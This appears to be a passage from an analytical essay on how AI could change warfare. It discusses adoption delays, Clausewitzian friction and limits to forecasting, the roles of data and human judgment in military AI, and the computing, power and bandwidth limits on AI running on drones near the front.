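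The number of other things that have to change along with the technology explains more of the cases. The B-29 needed a new bomb bay and a trained crew. A panzer division needed radios, motorised infantry, mobile repair crews and officers willing to act without waiting for orders, and each was worth much less without the others. Likewise, a mill owner could quickly replace a steam engine with an electric motor but needed a different building to get the full benefit.

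War speeds up adoption because it makes waiting dangerous and gives users daily evidence of what works. But it favours technologies that help immediately, and the pressure to adopt ends when the fighting does. The tank appeared in the First World War and matured over two decades of mostly peacetime work, and most of the laser-guided bomb's years of slow adoption came after Vietnam. How much of the speed comes from war itself is hard to tell, because forces that need help at once tend to choose technologies that need few complements. Drones in Ukraine, for example, had wartime pressure behind them and also needed few complements.

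### How far the old cases apply to AI

These examples are not a random sample. Economists study factory electrification partly because its delay was puzzling, and military writers return to 1940 because the side with more tanks lost. Few books are written about tools that soldiers adopt easily. Kreps mentions one such tool, the commercial GPS receivers that troops began using informally in the 1990s, before the military had standard training for them. Choosing famous delays makes adoption look slower than it usually was, although leaving out inventions that never became useful has the opposite effect. An average over a list like this would therefore mean little, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. Comparisons within a case, such as between Russian submarines and Russian telephones, are better evidence because more of the background stays the same.

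Software might take less time to change warfare than earlier technologies did, since copying it costs almost nothing and developers can change it during a war. Kreps points to Delta, Ukraine's system for combining battlefield information, which receives updates in days. The evidence from computers is mixed. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came late and unevenly. Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005 the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan.

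AI has the advantage of coming after those computers, so a headquarters that already has networks, screens and digital maps can install a language model much as the Air Forces fitted the atomic bomb to the B-29. But if staff officers use the model to write the same reports for the same meetings, they will repeat what happened at Taftville, where a motor replaced the steam engine but the shafts stayed.

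Kreps argued in November 2025 that AI reaches combat faster than earlier technologies did. Besides Maven's quick first use, she describes trials in exercises, soldiers improvising with commercial tools and developers updating systems during a war. India deployed Akashteer, an AI-supported air-defence network, in 2024 before fully writing down the procedures for using it.

Her comparison mixes two intervals. For the older weapons she measures the time until they became central to operations, and for AI the time until someone used it in combat. Older weapons also reached their first combat quickly:

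| Technology | Development began | First combat use | Central to a major campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 1915 | 1916 | 1940 |
| Laser-guided bomb | 1965 | 1968 | 1991 |
| Atomic bomb | 1942 | 1945 | 1945 |
| Project Maven | 2017 | 2017 | 2026 |

The last column involves some judgement. A historian of the First World War could argue for 1918 as the tank's date, and Steckler would probably dispute 2026 as Maven's. On the table's dates, Maven took nine years after its first use, compared with 24 for the tank and 23 for the laser-guided bomb. That supports a weaker version of Kreps's claim, that AI is being integrated faster than some famous earlier technologies but still over years. However, Maven is only one programme, and it had unusually strong backing from senior officials.

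Kreps does not treat first use as integration. Much of her paper is about how doctrine, training and oversight have fallen behind the tools, and she warns that exercises can make a tool look readier than it is. If she is right, more of the delay now comes after troops receive a system, and units may rely on it before they have learned when it fails.

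## Friction in war and the limits of prediction

Even after a force has integrated its AI, trained its units and revised its procedures, its battles will still not go to plan. In his unfinished book *On War*, published after his death in 1831, the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz called the reason friction, by which he meant everything that makes real war differ from war on paper. If friction limits what any amount of intelligence can achieve, it also limits the military payoff of advanced AI, which integration bottlenecks already delay.

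### Where friction comes from

Clausewitz's first known use of the word "friction" was in a letter to his future wife in September 1806, less than three weeks before France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstädt. He complained that the Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. He later broadened the idea considerably. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts (2004) finds eight sources of friction in *On War*, among them danger and a poor fit between a war's aims and its means. The sources most relevant to AI are chance, fatigue, missing information and an opponent who reacts. Watts, who flew over North Vietnam and later helped lead the Air Force's survey of the 1991 Gulf War, takes many of his examples from that war.

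Chance covers accidents that nobody can foresee in detail, such as bad weather. On the second and third nights of the 1991 air campaign, low cloud over Baghdad thwarted or prevented more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft.

Fatigue and fear make people think less clearly. Software does not get tired, so AI could remove some of this friction from a headquarters, though not from the crews who load the weapons and repair the drones.

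Missing information includes facts that someone has but nobody recognises as important. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study, which Watts relies on, found that the United States had never had so complete a picture of an enemy, but the useful signals were mixed in with many irrelevant and misleading ones. An AI that reads everything might help with this problem, but it would help less with facts that no sensor has collected. By the last days of the Gulf War, the American-led coalition had identified fewer than half of the sites in Iraq's nuclear programme.

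Those sites were hard to find because Iraq had reacted to an earlier attack. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak reactor, which could have produced plutonium. Iraq switched to enriching uranium, which required no large reactor, and then dispersed the work, duplicated it and built decoys. Clausewitz thought this kind of reaction made war different from any craft that works on passive material.

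### Whether technology abolishes friction or moves it

Watts argues that technology may reduce friction in one area, but that friction will then grow in others, often in ways nobody predicted. A digital network, for example, gives commanders a better picture of the battlefield, but it also gives an enemy more ways to plant false information, overloads its users and pressures them to decide faster. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024), an article in the Naval War College Review, makes a similar claim about newer sensors, networks and autonomous systems.

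The Gulf War provides evidence that better technology can reduce friction, but also that friction persists. After three days, coalition pilots began bombing from higher altitudes to avoid Iraqi guns and short-range missiles, which made their unguided bombs less accurate and so exchanged one kind of friction for another. The aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs already flew at medium altitude and lost little accuracy, so the better weapon had removed most of the trade-off for them. In late January, an experimental radar aircraft detected at least two Iraqi brigades moving at night, and air attacks stopped them before they reached the Saudi border. But a month later, on the fourth day of the ground offensive, the coalition's commander did not know where his own leading units were.

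Watts also compares 1991 with Germany's defeat of France in 1940. He looks at how quickly each side made decisions and how many workable options it had left, and concludes that the gap in friction between winner and loser was about the same in both campaigns. He admits that these are rough indicators and that nobody has a general measure of friction. The comparison is also weak evidence that friction has not diminished, because the gap could stay the same while friction fell on both sides.

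He traces friction to the limits of human bodies and minds, the scattering of information across places and times, and the unpredictability of combat. Autonomous weapons could reduce the first by taking people out of some decisions. The other two would remain even if machines did all the fighting.

### How small errors limit forecasts

In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), the historian Alan Beyerchen gives the standard account of why combat might be inherently unpredictable. He argues that Clausewitz understood war as a nonlinear system. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes and the whole equals the sum of its parts. A nonlinear system breaks at least one of these rules. Some nonlinear systems are also chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow into large ones, even when the system obeys exact laws.

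Beyerchen's example comes from *On War*, where Clausewitz compares theory to an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum released above three equal magnets swings in a long, irregular path before coming to rest. Observers can predict the general kind of path but can't measure the starting position precisely enough to produce the same path twice.

The mathematics shows how little better measurement helps in such a system. Suppose that a forecast starts with an error *e* and that the error doubles every period *D*. After time *t* the error is *e* × 2^(*t*/*D*). If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, it lasts for

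*T* = *D* × log₂(*E*/*e*).

Measuring ten times more accurately cuts the initial error *e* to *e*/10, which extends the forecast by *D* × log₂10, or about 3.3 times the doubling time *D*. In a hypothetical example, a staff's picture of the battlefield is 1 percent wrong, the error doubles every day, and plans fail once it reaches 32 percent, so the forecast lasts five days. Sensors ten times as accurate would extend it to 8.3 days, and sensors a thousand times as accurate to about 15. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the same data but could not change *D*, which is a property of the war.

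Nobody has measured *D* for a war, and it probably varies greatly within one. An estimate of a port's location will still be right next month, while an estimate of a fighter aircraft's location may be useless in seconds. A force that updates its picture every hour and can change its plans as quickly rarely needs a forecast for the whole week. The limit matters most for decisions that commanders must make long in advance, such as where to send a division that takes weeks to arrive.

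A simple computer model shows how reactions can make a battle unpredictable. In 1991 James Dewar and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, simulated a fight between a Blue and a Red force. In the version Watts reproduces, Blue loses one soldier at each step for every 2,048 in the Red force, and Red loses one for every 512 in the Blue force. Each side calls for reinforcements in blocks of 300 when its losses or the force ratio passes a set threshold, and withdraws at a different threshold.

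When Blue started with 830 soldiers, the results made sense, because Blue won every battle against a Red force of 1,500 to 2,696 and lost to any larger force. When Blue started with 500, Red could win with as few as 884 soldiers and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changed repeatedly in between. Adding soldiers to Red's force could therefore turn a Red victory into a defeat. These reversals generally disappeared when the researchers fixed the reinforcements in advance, so that neither side reacted to the battle.

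Dewar's team warned against assuming that real battles behave like their model. Watts goes further and treats the result as support for Clausewitz's view that interaction makes war unpredictable. But a large enough advantage made the outcome predictable in the model. Red never won with fewer than 884 soldiers and never lost with more than 1,623. Chaos is therefore a better argument against counting on victory in a close contest than against the possibility of a decisive advantage.

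Beyerchen's evidence is a close reading of *On War*, not data from battles. *War Is the Storm* (2022) extends his reading and places complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory. Even if both are right about Clausewitz, it does not follow that any particular war is chaotic, because many nonlinear systems are stable.

### Guessing against an opponent who randomises

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would struggle to predict an enemy who is trying to be unpredictable. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that this limits the value of genius in war. Weisiger points out that adversaries learn to use mixed strategies, the game theory term for choosing among options at random with set probabilities.

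The simplest example is a game called matching pennies. Two players secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose that your opponent chooses heads with probability *p*, and that you are trying to match and choose heads with probability *q*. You win with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If *p* is one half, this expression equals one half whatever *q* is. A perfect reasoner then does no better than a child, because there is no pattern to find.

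The odds are even only because the game treats the players alike. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can reinforce only one of them. An attack always succeeds where the defender has not reinforced, and succeeds with probability *c* where he has. If the defender decides by tossing a coin, the attacker wins with probability (1 + *c*)/2, which is again one half when *c* is zero. If AI gives the attacker better weapons and tactics, so that *c* rises to 0.6, he wins 80 percent of the time, even though the coin toss still prevents him from predicting where the defender will reinforce.

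People are also bad at being random. In laboratory games, they tend to switch between options too often. Against someone who switches 60 percent of the time, a program that always predicts a switch has a 60 percent chance of winning any single round, but about a 97 percent chance of finishing ahead over 100 rounds. Better prediction should therefore help more in thousands of small encounters, such as drones hunting supply trucks, than in a single large offensive. A commander who suspects that the enemy is predicting his choices can use a random-number generator to make them.

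Clausewitz thought that war most resembled a game of cards. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and in 2019 its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables. Both programs used strategies that were hard to exploit and profited from the humans' mistakes, without relying mainly on finding patterns in their play. This is possible in poker because a bad bet can lose money even against an opponent who has not predicted it. War also gives commanders many chances to make bad decisions, so a machine could gain an advantage from sound decisions without predicting the enemy's. But the programs could practise over an enormous number of hands under fixed rules, which no military can do for a war.

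### Weisiger on genius and speed

Weisiger applies his argument to Germany's victory in 1940, which depended on deceiving the French and British about the main target. If the Allies had understood the plan sooner and sent troops towards the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attacking army. He argues that an AGI might have identified the best gamble available to Germany, but the plan would still have been a gamble.

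This reading is persuasive about the decision to attack but explains less of what followed. Watts notes that on the morning of 13 May, hours before German armour crossed the Meuse, French commanders still expected the main attack to come through central Belgium. The Germans then made decisions so much faster than their opponents that he compares the campaign to a chess game in which one side moves twice for each of the other's moves. That speed helped turn a successful gamble into a rout. A defender with better AI might also have noticed the danger in time, and the gamble would then have failed.

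Weisiger gives other reasons to doubt that genius would be decisive. Today's AI solves hard problems but still makes basic errors of reasoning, so an enemy could look for blind spots in a military AGI, especially when it was new. An AGI might find the least bloody way through a prepared defence, but many soldiers could still die. He considers cyberattack the likeliest area for a large advantage. Even there, he expects critical systems to be protected by air gaps, which physically separate computers from outside networks, because he sees no reliable way around them. Air gaps can fail, however. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control systems had no connection to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a removable drive.

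Weisiger grants that AGI would certainly act faster than people, and that this could allow drone swarms to overwhelm local defences. But enemies respond, as in Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jamming and nets. Firepower between equal opponents is so intense that any useful platform soon becomes a target, so a force would have to keep replacing its losses. The rate of resupply would then limit how much an AGI could accomplish, much as the stock of missiles limits the value of finding targets faster. He also thinks many of the benefits of speed will arrive well before AGI, which would leave less for AGI to add.

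The argument about enemy responses depends on how long those responses take. If one side's AI could design and field a new tactic every week while the other side needed months to answer each one, the slower side would always be defending against an earlier attack. Weisiger would presumably reply that new equipment still has to come from factories, which is a good argument for drones but a weaker one for software.

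His remaining arguments concern what victory can achieve. He believes that no rational government would try to destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal when one surviving weapon could do intolerable damage. He also observes that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. He therefore expects that being first to use AGI in war will give a country less of an advantage than many people assume. He states that the nuclear argument depends on nuclear weapons remaining easier to hide than to find.

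### RAND's four competitions

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study published in January, Burdette and colleagues (2026) divide warfare into four contests and ask how AI could affect each. The contests are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, the study starts from the assumption that AI has removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. Burdette and colleagues describe the result as a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment. They reason about what would follow if intelligence were abundant, but do not test whether a military could reach that point.

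They do not conclude that AI will make the battlefield transparent, and they recommend that American forces look for ways to use AI in deception, which would make little sense if forces could always be found. Concealment also matters in matching pennies, where a random choice protects a player only while the coin stays hidden. Likewise, if sensors can see where an army is gathering, it no longer matters how its commander chose the place. AI can improve the analysis of sensor data, but it can also coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and misleading movements on a scale that human staffs could not manage.

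The RAND team favours mission command, in which a senior officer sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. A central system needs communications that an enemy can jam, and its failure would affect every unit at once. Cheap AI can also be put into each unit, so decentralised forces need not be less well informed about their own surroundings. The argument for centralisation is that a machine that can absorb every report might direct a whole army from one place. That argument would be stronger in a war where communications stayed secure.

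ScienceBlog describes a scenario in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones every time, according to a model from the First World War. The model is presumably Frederick Lanchester's square law, which makes a force's strength proportional to the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Under that law, 950 drones would equal 95 opponents that were each a hundred times as effective. The swarm wins every time only if neither side does anything unexpected. Dewar's simulation used the same kind of attrition equations, and its results became erratic once the two sides could react.

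If the RAND team is right, large numbers and successful deception would still be advantages in a war where intelligence is plentiful. This fits Weisiger's view and suggests that factories would be the next bottleneck. But both works are arguments about systems that do not yet exist, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent tests would be.

### Seeing further than the enemy

A military can gain an advantage by predicting a war better than its opponent does, even if its predictions are imperfect. Watts makes this idea central to his theory, arguing that the difference between the two sides' friction decides battles, so trying to eliminate one's own is a distraction. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist, complained that Clausewitz focused on overcoming his own side's friction and neglected the benefits of increasing the enemy's, according to RealClearWorld's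 *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023). AI could do both, for example by speeding up one side's planning and flooding the other's headquarters with false reports.

The formula for forecast error supports this objection. Sensors ten times as accurate extend a forecast by only 3.3 *D*, but that is also how much further ahead a force with them can forecast than a rival without them. In the earlier example, one side's forecast lasts 8.3 days and the other's lasts five. If both need six days to move a reserve division, only the side with the better forecast can have it in place before an attack. The better forecast makes no difference if the move takes ten days, because neither side can finish it in time.

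## Data and judgment

A military needs information to forecast a war better than its enemy does, and someone must judge which outcomes matter most before it can act on the forecast. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that AI makes information and judgment more valuable, and that good information and sound judgment are hard to get in war. Avi Goldfarb studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay is an international relations scholar at Georgia Tech and a former US Navy intelligence officer. They wrote before the release of ChatGPT, about narrower systems than armed forces now use.

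### What cheap prediction makes valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. They write in The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* that an AI can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

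A little decision theory makes the division exact. Suppose an AI estimates a probability *p* that a vehicle is a missile launcher and not a civilian truck. Let *B* be the value of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of destroying a truck. On average, a strike does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The AI estimates *p*, the probability that a strike would be correct, but someone has to supply *B*, the benefit of a correct strike, and *C*, the harm of a wrong one. An officer who thinks a wrong strike is 9 times as bad as a correct one is good will require 90 percent certainty, while one who thinks it is 99 times as bad will require 99 percent. If the AI's estimate is 95 percent, the first officer will approve the strike and the second will not.

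When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. Cheaper bread, for example, increases demand for butter. Machine learning makes predictions less expensive to produce, which raises the value of the data and judgment used with them. But enemies hide or falsify data, and governments, armed services and allies disagree about aims and acceptable harm. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect militaries that rely on AI to become more complex, because they will need more people to manage data and make decisions. They also expect enemies to attack the data and judgment that these militaries rely on.

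Better prediction does not always make human judgment more valuable. Two officers may disagree about whether to strike an uncertain target, but if the AI's confidence in the target rises to 99.9 percent, both will strike and their disagreement stops mattering. However, an AI that finds ten times as many possible targets creates ten times as many decisions. Demand for judgment grows only if the new hard decisions outnumber the old ones that have become easy.

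Who makes these decisions depends on whether leaders can state their judgment in advance. If they can, a machine can apply one person's rule to thousands of cases, which concentrates power at the top. Otherwise, people lower down must decide case by case. Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), that even junior soldiers would need both political sense and enough technical skill to reprogram a system when something unforeseen happened.

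The evidence that militaries become more complex is mixed. The Army corps that used Maven to match a far larger targeting staff is a counterexample, at least inside its headquarters. But AI has also created administrative work. US Strategic Command is setting up a registry of its AI models and a way to track who has access to them, according to GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*. Nobody seems to have published a count of all the people, military and civilian, who keep a system like Maven running.

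### Which military tasks suit AI

The 2020 essay sorts military tasks by how much data they offer and how hard the judgments are:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines do better, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon fires on the wrong target |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

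The mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks are the clearest commercial example of the top-left cell. They follow well-mapped routes and rarely need human help, according to Georgia Tech's summary of the research. The top-right cell is dangerous because a machine with a clear goal will act even when its information is poor.

A clear goal can also be the wrong one. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, a 2025 article from Marine Corps University, notes that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, relied on body counts in Vietnam. Automating the counts would only have helped the Americans pursue a poor measure of success more efficiently, even though staffs had the plentiful data and simple objective that seem to make a task especially suitable for automation.

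Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, checks war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning, including clear feedback, large sets of examples and a task that changes slowly. Only one, tolerance for error, seems to him easier to meet in war, and not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues. He concludes that AI will work best in the parts of military life that most resemble peace.

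The use of Maven in the Iran campaign counts against this conclusion, because targeting is a wartime activity. Lindsay replied in March that the United States could use AI this way only because of decades of investment, infrastructure and skilled personnel (Georgia Tech, 2026). This is plausible, and targeting in a headquarters is also a fairly bureaucratic process. But his answer weakens the claim that good data is hard to get in war, because a rich military can spend years collecting data on a known adversary and have it ready before fighting starts.

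### Why military data is hard to get and to trust

Some data are scarce because the events they record are rare. Steckler compares military systems with Waymo's self-driving cars, whose latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where the cars will operate. Nothing similar exists for most military settings. An executive at Blue Water Autonomy, which builds crewless ships, says such ships still detect whales less well than people do because there are too few examples to train on. The shortage is probably less severe for Ukraine and Russia, which fly millions of camera-carrying drones a year over the same battlefields. It is much worse for a naval war between the United States and China, because no such war has been fought and there is no footage of one.

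Collecting more examples of rare events does not always help. Steckler cites research in which autonomous vehicles trained on crash data learned to swerve so violently that they crashed more often.

A military may also own data that it cannot use. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army program to supply the service with trustworthy AI, said the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", spread "all over the place" and unlabelled. The chief technology officer of an AI task force for the Navy's surface ships said the service was capturing only "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produced. Money and software can help the Army sort and label its data, but they cannot recover data the Navy never saved.

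Secrecy makes even well-organised records hard to reach. At a conference in 2026, Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, said the toughest challenge was adoption, which included running AI "in the right enclave" and giving it the material it needed. An enclave is a part of a network that holds information of a particular sensitivity. Jananne Swoopes, a deputy director for intelligence on the Joint Staff, said the staffs for operations, supply, planning and communications needed to share data much faster. Both remarks, reported by GovCIO Media, came after the Iran campaign and months after Hegseth had given the services 30 days to catalogue their data. Cataloguing a record lets people find out that it exists, but doesn't give them permission to open it. Some of these barriers are worth keeping, because a system that can read everything would be a valuable target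 for spies. Allies also add their own restrictions.

Data also goes out of date. The computer scientist David Parnas made this point in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. The software controlling the interceptors had to include assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, but the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Parnas knew that programmers often repaired military software in the field, and that the Navy flew them to its ships by helicopter, but a missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which was too short for such repairs. Lindsay adds that if AI makes war faster, conditions will change faster and training data will go out of date sooner.

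Out-of-date data is a more serious bottleneck in a short war, or in the first days of a long one, because there is less time to update systems. Ukraine has had years to update its software, and Maven's suppliers had time to retrain their algorithms during the same war.

### Deceiving the machine and its users

An enemy can deliberately make the data misleading. In one well-known trial, US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes or pretending to be trees. A human guard would have noticed a moving box. The trick probably worked because the software had learned to recognize how people usually look, not to detect suspicious things in general. Steckler reports that both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat from thermal sensors.

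Decoys can waste a force's weapons. Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers and sets out 900 decoys, and a detector flags 90 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the decoys. That is 90 launchers and 90 decoys, so if the force strikes everything flagged, half of its strikes hit decoys. If a better detector flags only 1 percent of the decoys, the number of false targets falls to 9. To waste as many strikes as before, the enemy would need 9,000 decoys, or 900 that are good enough to fool the new detector 10 percent of the time.

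Decoys fooled people long before AI existed, and a machine that compares data from several kinds of sensor may be harder to fool than a tired analyst. AI carries a special risk because every copy of a model makes the same mistake, so a trick that works once may work everywhere until someone notices. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", though the reports do not show that the techniques work. These include corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms and striking its data infrastructure.

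Attacks on judgment are less direct. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to spread disinformation, strain alliances and present targets that are harder to justify attacking. When AI becomes good at solving a problem, they write, a clever adversary "will attempt to change the problem". They predict that this will make wars longer and less decisive. Iran's pressure on shipping after the United States had struck thousands of targets fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence about AI because Iran had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz for decades before Maven existed.

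### Whether newer models weaken the argument

In his 2023 article, Lindsay responded to the arrival of ChatGPT by arguing that generative AI still makes statistical predictions, that judgment remains a human task and that AGI is science fiction. His description of how language models work is defensible, but working by prediction does not limit what they can do, because a program that accurately predicts what an excellent planner would write next will produce an excellent plan.

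Newer models partly weaken the premise about data because they reduce the need for training examples. A model already trained on a vast range of text and images may need only a description or a few pictures of a new weapon to recognise it. It still needs current facts, such as where the launchers are this morning, and it cannot read files it has no permission to open. Models that write software can help organise messy records, but they cannot recover sensor readings that a ship discarded.

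Newer models may need less combat data for training, but no public test seems to have measured how much less. Steckler found that systems combining camera images with language-based reasoning remained largely in simulations and demonstrations, and that reasoning models on drones took far longer to reach a decision than combat would allow. The newer models might also be better at spotting a person walking under a box, but an enemy could test its disguises on similar commercial models before using them.

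The premise about judgment makes one claim about ability and another about authority. The claim about ability has weakened. Johnson (2022) expected the line between machine prediction and human judgment to blur, and a model given a commander's past orders might estimate the commander's values for *B* and *C* quite well. According to *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, the notes to a podcast interview, Goldfarb accepts that judgment sometimes becomes predictable, but adds that goals and values are often unstable, implicit and hard to write down.

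In the same interview he classed the ability to recognise that a problem is out of context as prediction, which AI might learn. This is a large concession, because the 2020 essay said that people were needed to notice when changing conditions had made data irrelevant, and much of what officers call judgment is this ability. If machines can learn it, the main task left for people is choosing values.

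The claim about authority still holds. An AI might predict what each of the two officers would decide, but this does not settle which of them should prevail. That is a question of accountability, and better models don't change it. A government could still choose to let the machine decide, so human judgment slows a force only as much as its leaders want.

In his recent economic work, Goldfarb is also less confident that people will remain necessary. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2025) models an economy with plentiful AI "geniuses". Human geniuses at first move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, but AI may eventually displace routine workers completely if it becomes nearly as efficient as the human geniuses. The model does not cover war, where unfamiliar situations are common and people might keep their advantage for longer. In an article for the IMF (2025),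 the same three economists still stressed that management practices, infrastructure and regulation change slowly, which supports premise 3 however capable AI becomes.

Military trials of language models have produced mixed results. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that the Donovan system lacked the computational and geospatial reasoning planners need to work out distances and timings. They also found that procurement problems had held back improvements, so their finding describes what the Army had available more than what the best models could do. An article in Military Strategy Magazine draws on experiments at the Army War College to question whether language models are suitable for planning whole campaigns. A team writing in War on the Rocks was more favourable after a pilot project, but one of its members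 worked for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military. The team also thought officers would need new training in questioning a model's answers.

That instruction may matter more as the models improve. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes research suggesting that wide use of language models can weaken people's own thinking, and found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring this effect on its users. A former senior officer told the publication that about two weeks into any conflict, commanders have worked through their target lists and start demanding more. Staff would then have to judge a growing number of machine-generated targets, possibly with less practice at doing so unaided.

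## Computing power, electricity and bandwidth at the front

The most capable AI models run in data centres because they need far more memory and electricity than a soldier or a small drone can carry. Users reach them over a network, and a staff officer at a headquarters rarely needs to know where the model runs. Near the front, however, the network may fail just when a unit needs it, leaving the unit with only the AI that its own equipment can run.

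### How a unit loses the data centre

The most common cause is jamming, in which a transmitter floods a radio frequency with noise. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, and larger ones cover wide areas. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones.

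Hills and buildings also block radio signals, and relays to get around them are not always available. The enemy can destroy communications equipment too. Rubicon, a Russian drone unit founded in August 2024, hunts antennas and satellite terminals, according to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026).

Even a working link can be dangerous, because transmissions can give away a position. Ukraine keeps many of its radars switched off so that Russia cannot find and attack them. Steckler reports that, to avoid detection, units have lowered the resolution of the images their drones send back.

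A working link may also be too slow. CSIS puts the delay between drone and pilot at two to three seconds, and a drone flying at 80 km/h covers 44 to 67 metres in that time. A model running remotely over such a link could choose a target but could not reliably steer the drone into a moving one.

### Memory and speed

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. The memory they occupy is

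bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but makes a model somewhat less accurate. Four bits is a common choice for small computers. At four bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes (GB). Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, needs about 525 GB if it has 1.05 trillion parameters. Both need some extra memory for the text they are processing.

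NVIDIA's Jetson modules are small computers for robots and drones. NVIDIA lists the T4000 with 64 GB of memory and a power draw of 40 to 70 watts, and the T5000 with 128 GB and 40 to 130 watts. The T5000 went on general sale in August 2025 (Maheshwari, 2025, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*). One T5000 could hold the smaller model many times over. The larger model would need five, which together could draw up to 650 watts.

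Fitting a model into memory does not make it fast. To generate each token, meaning a word or part of a word, the processor has to read the weights from memory. For a single user, therefore,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

Each module can read 273 GB a second. The 8-billion-parameter model can therefore generate at most about 68 tokens a second (273 ÷ 4). The trillion-parameter model could generate at most about one token every two seconds (273 ÷ 525), even if one module had enough memory to hold it.

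Many large models read only some of their weights for each token. If the larger model used 50 billion parameters for each token, it would read 25 GB and its ceiling would rise to about 11 tokens a second, but all 525 GB would still have to fit in memory. Some software also exceeds the ceiling by having a small model predict several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass.

The ceiling matters most for models that reason at length before they answer. At 68 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take about 15 seconds, long enough for a drone at 80 km/h to travel more than 300 metres. The limit does not apply to a vision model that only labels an object or draws a box round it, because it generates no text.

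### What a computer costs in flying time

A drone's computer and motors share a battery. If flying takes *F* watts and the computer takes *C* watts, the drone can fly for *F*/(*F* + *C*) of the time it could without the computer.

If a quadcopter uses 500 watts to fly and has a range of 30 km, a T5000 at full power would cut the range to about 24 km, while a 10-watt computer would cut it by less than 1 km. An aircraft that needs less power to fly would lose a larger share of its range. Russia's V2U, an electric attack drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres, flies for up to an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. If a similar aircraft used 150 watts to cruise and could fly for an hour, the T5000 would reduce its flight time to 32 minutes and the 10-watt computer would reduce it to 56 minutes.

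These figures for flight power are invented, and they leave out the weight of the computer and its cooling. They are also relevant only when endurance matters. A one-way attack drone whose target is ten minutes away can waste half its battery and still reach it. The computer's price may then be a bigger obstacle than its power consumption, since crews expect to lose the drone.

### Sending the video somewhere else

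If the drone cannot carry a large model, it could send its video to one running elsewhere. Suppose 100 drones each send compressed video at 2 megabits a second, or 200 megabits a second in all. A tactical radio network with 10 megabits a second to share could carry five of the feeds, and a satellite terminal that uploads 20 megabits a second could carry ten. Real equipment varies widely, but a unit with many drones can easily produce more video than it can send.

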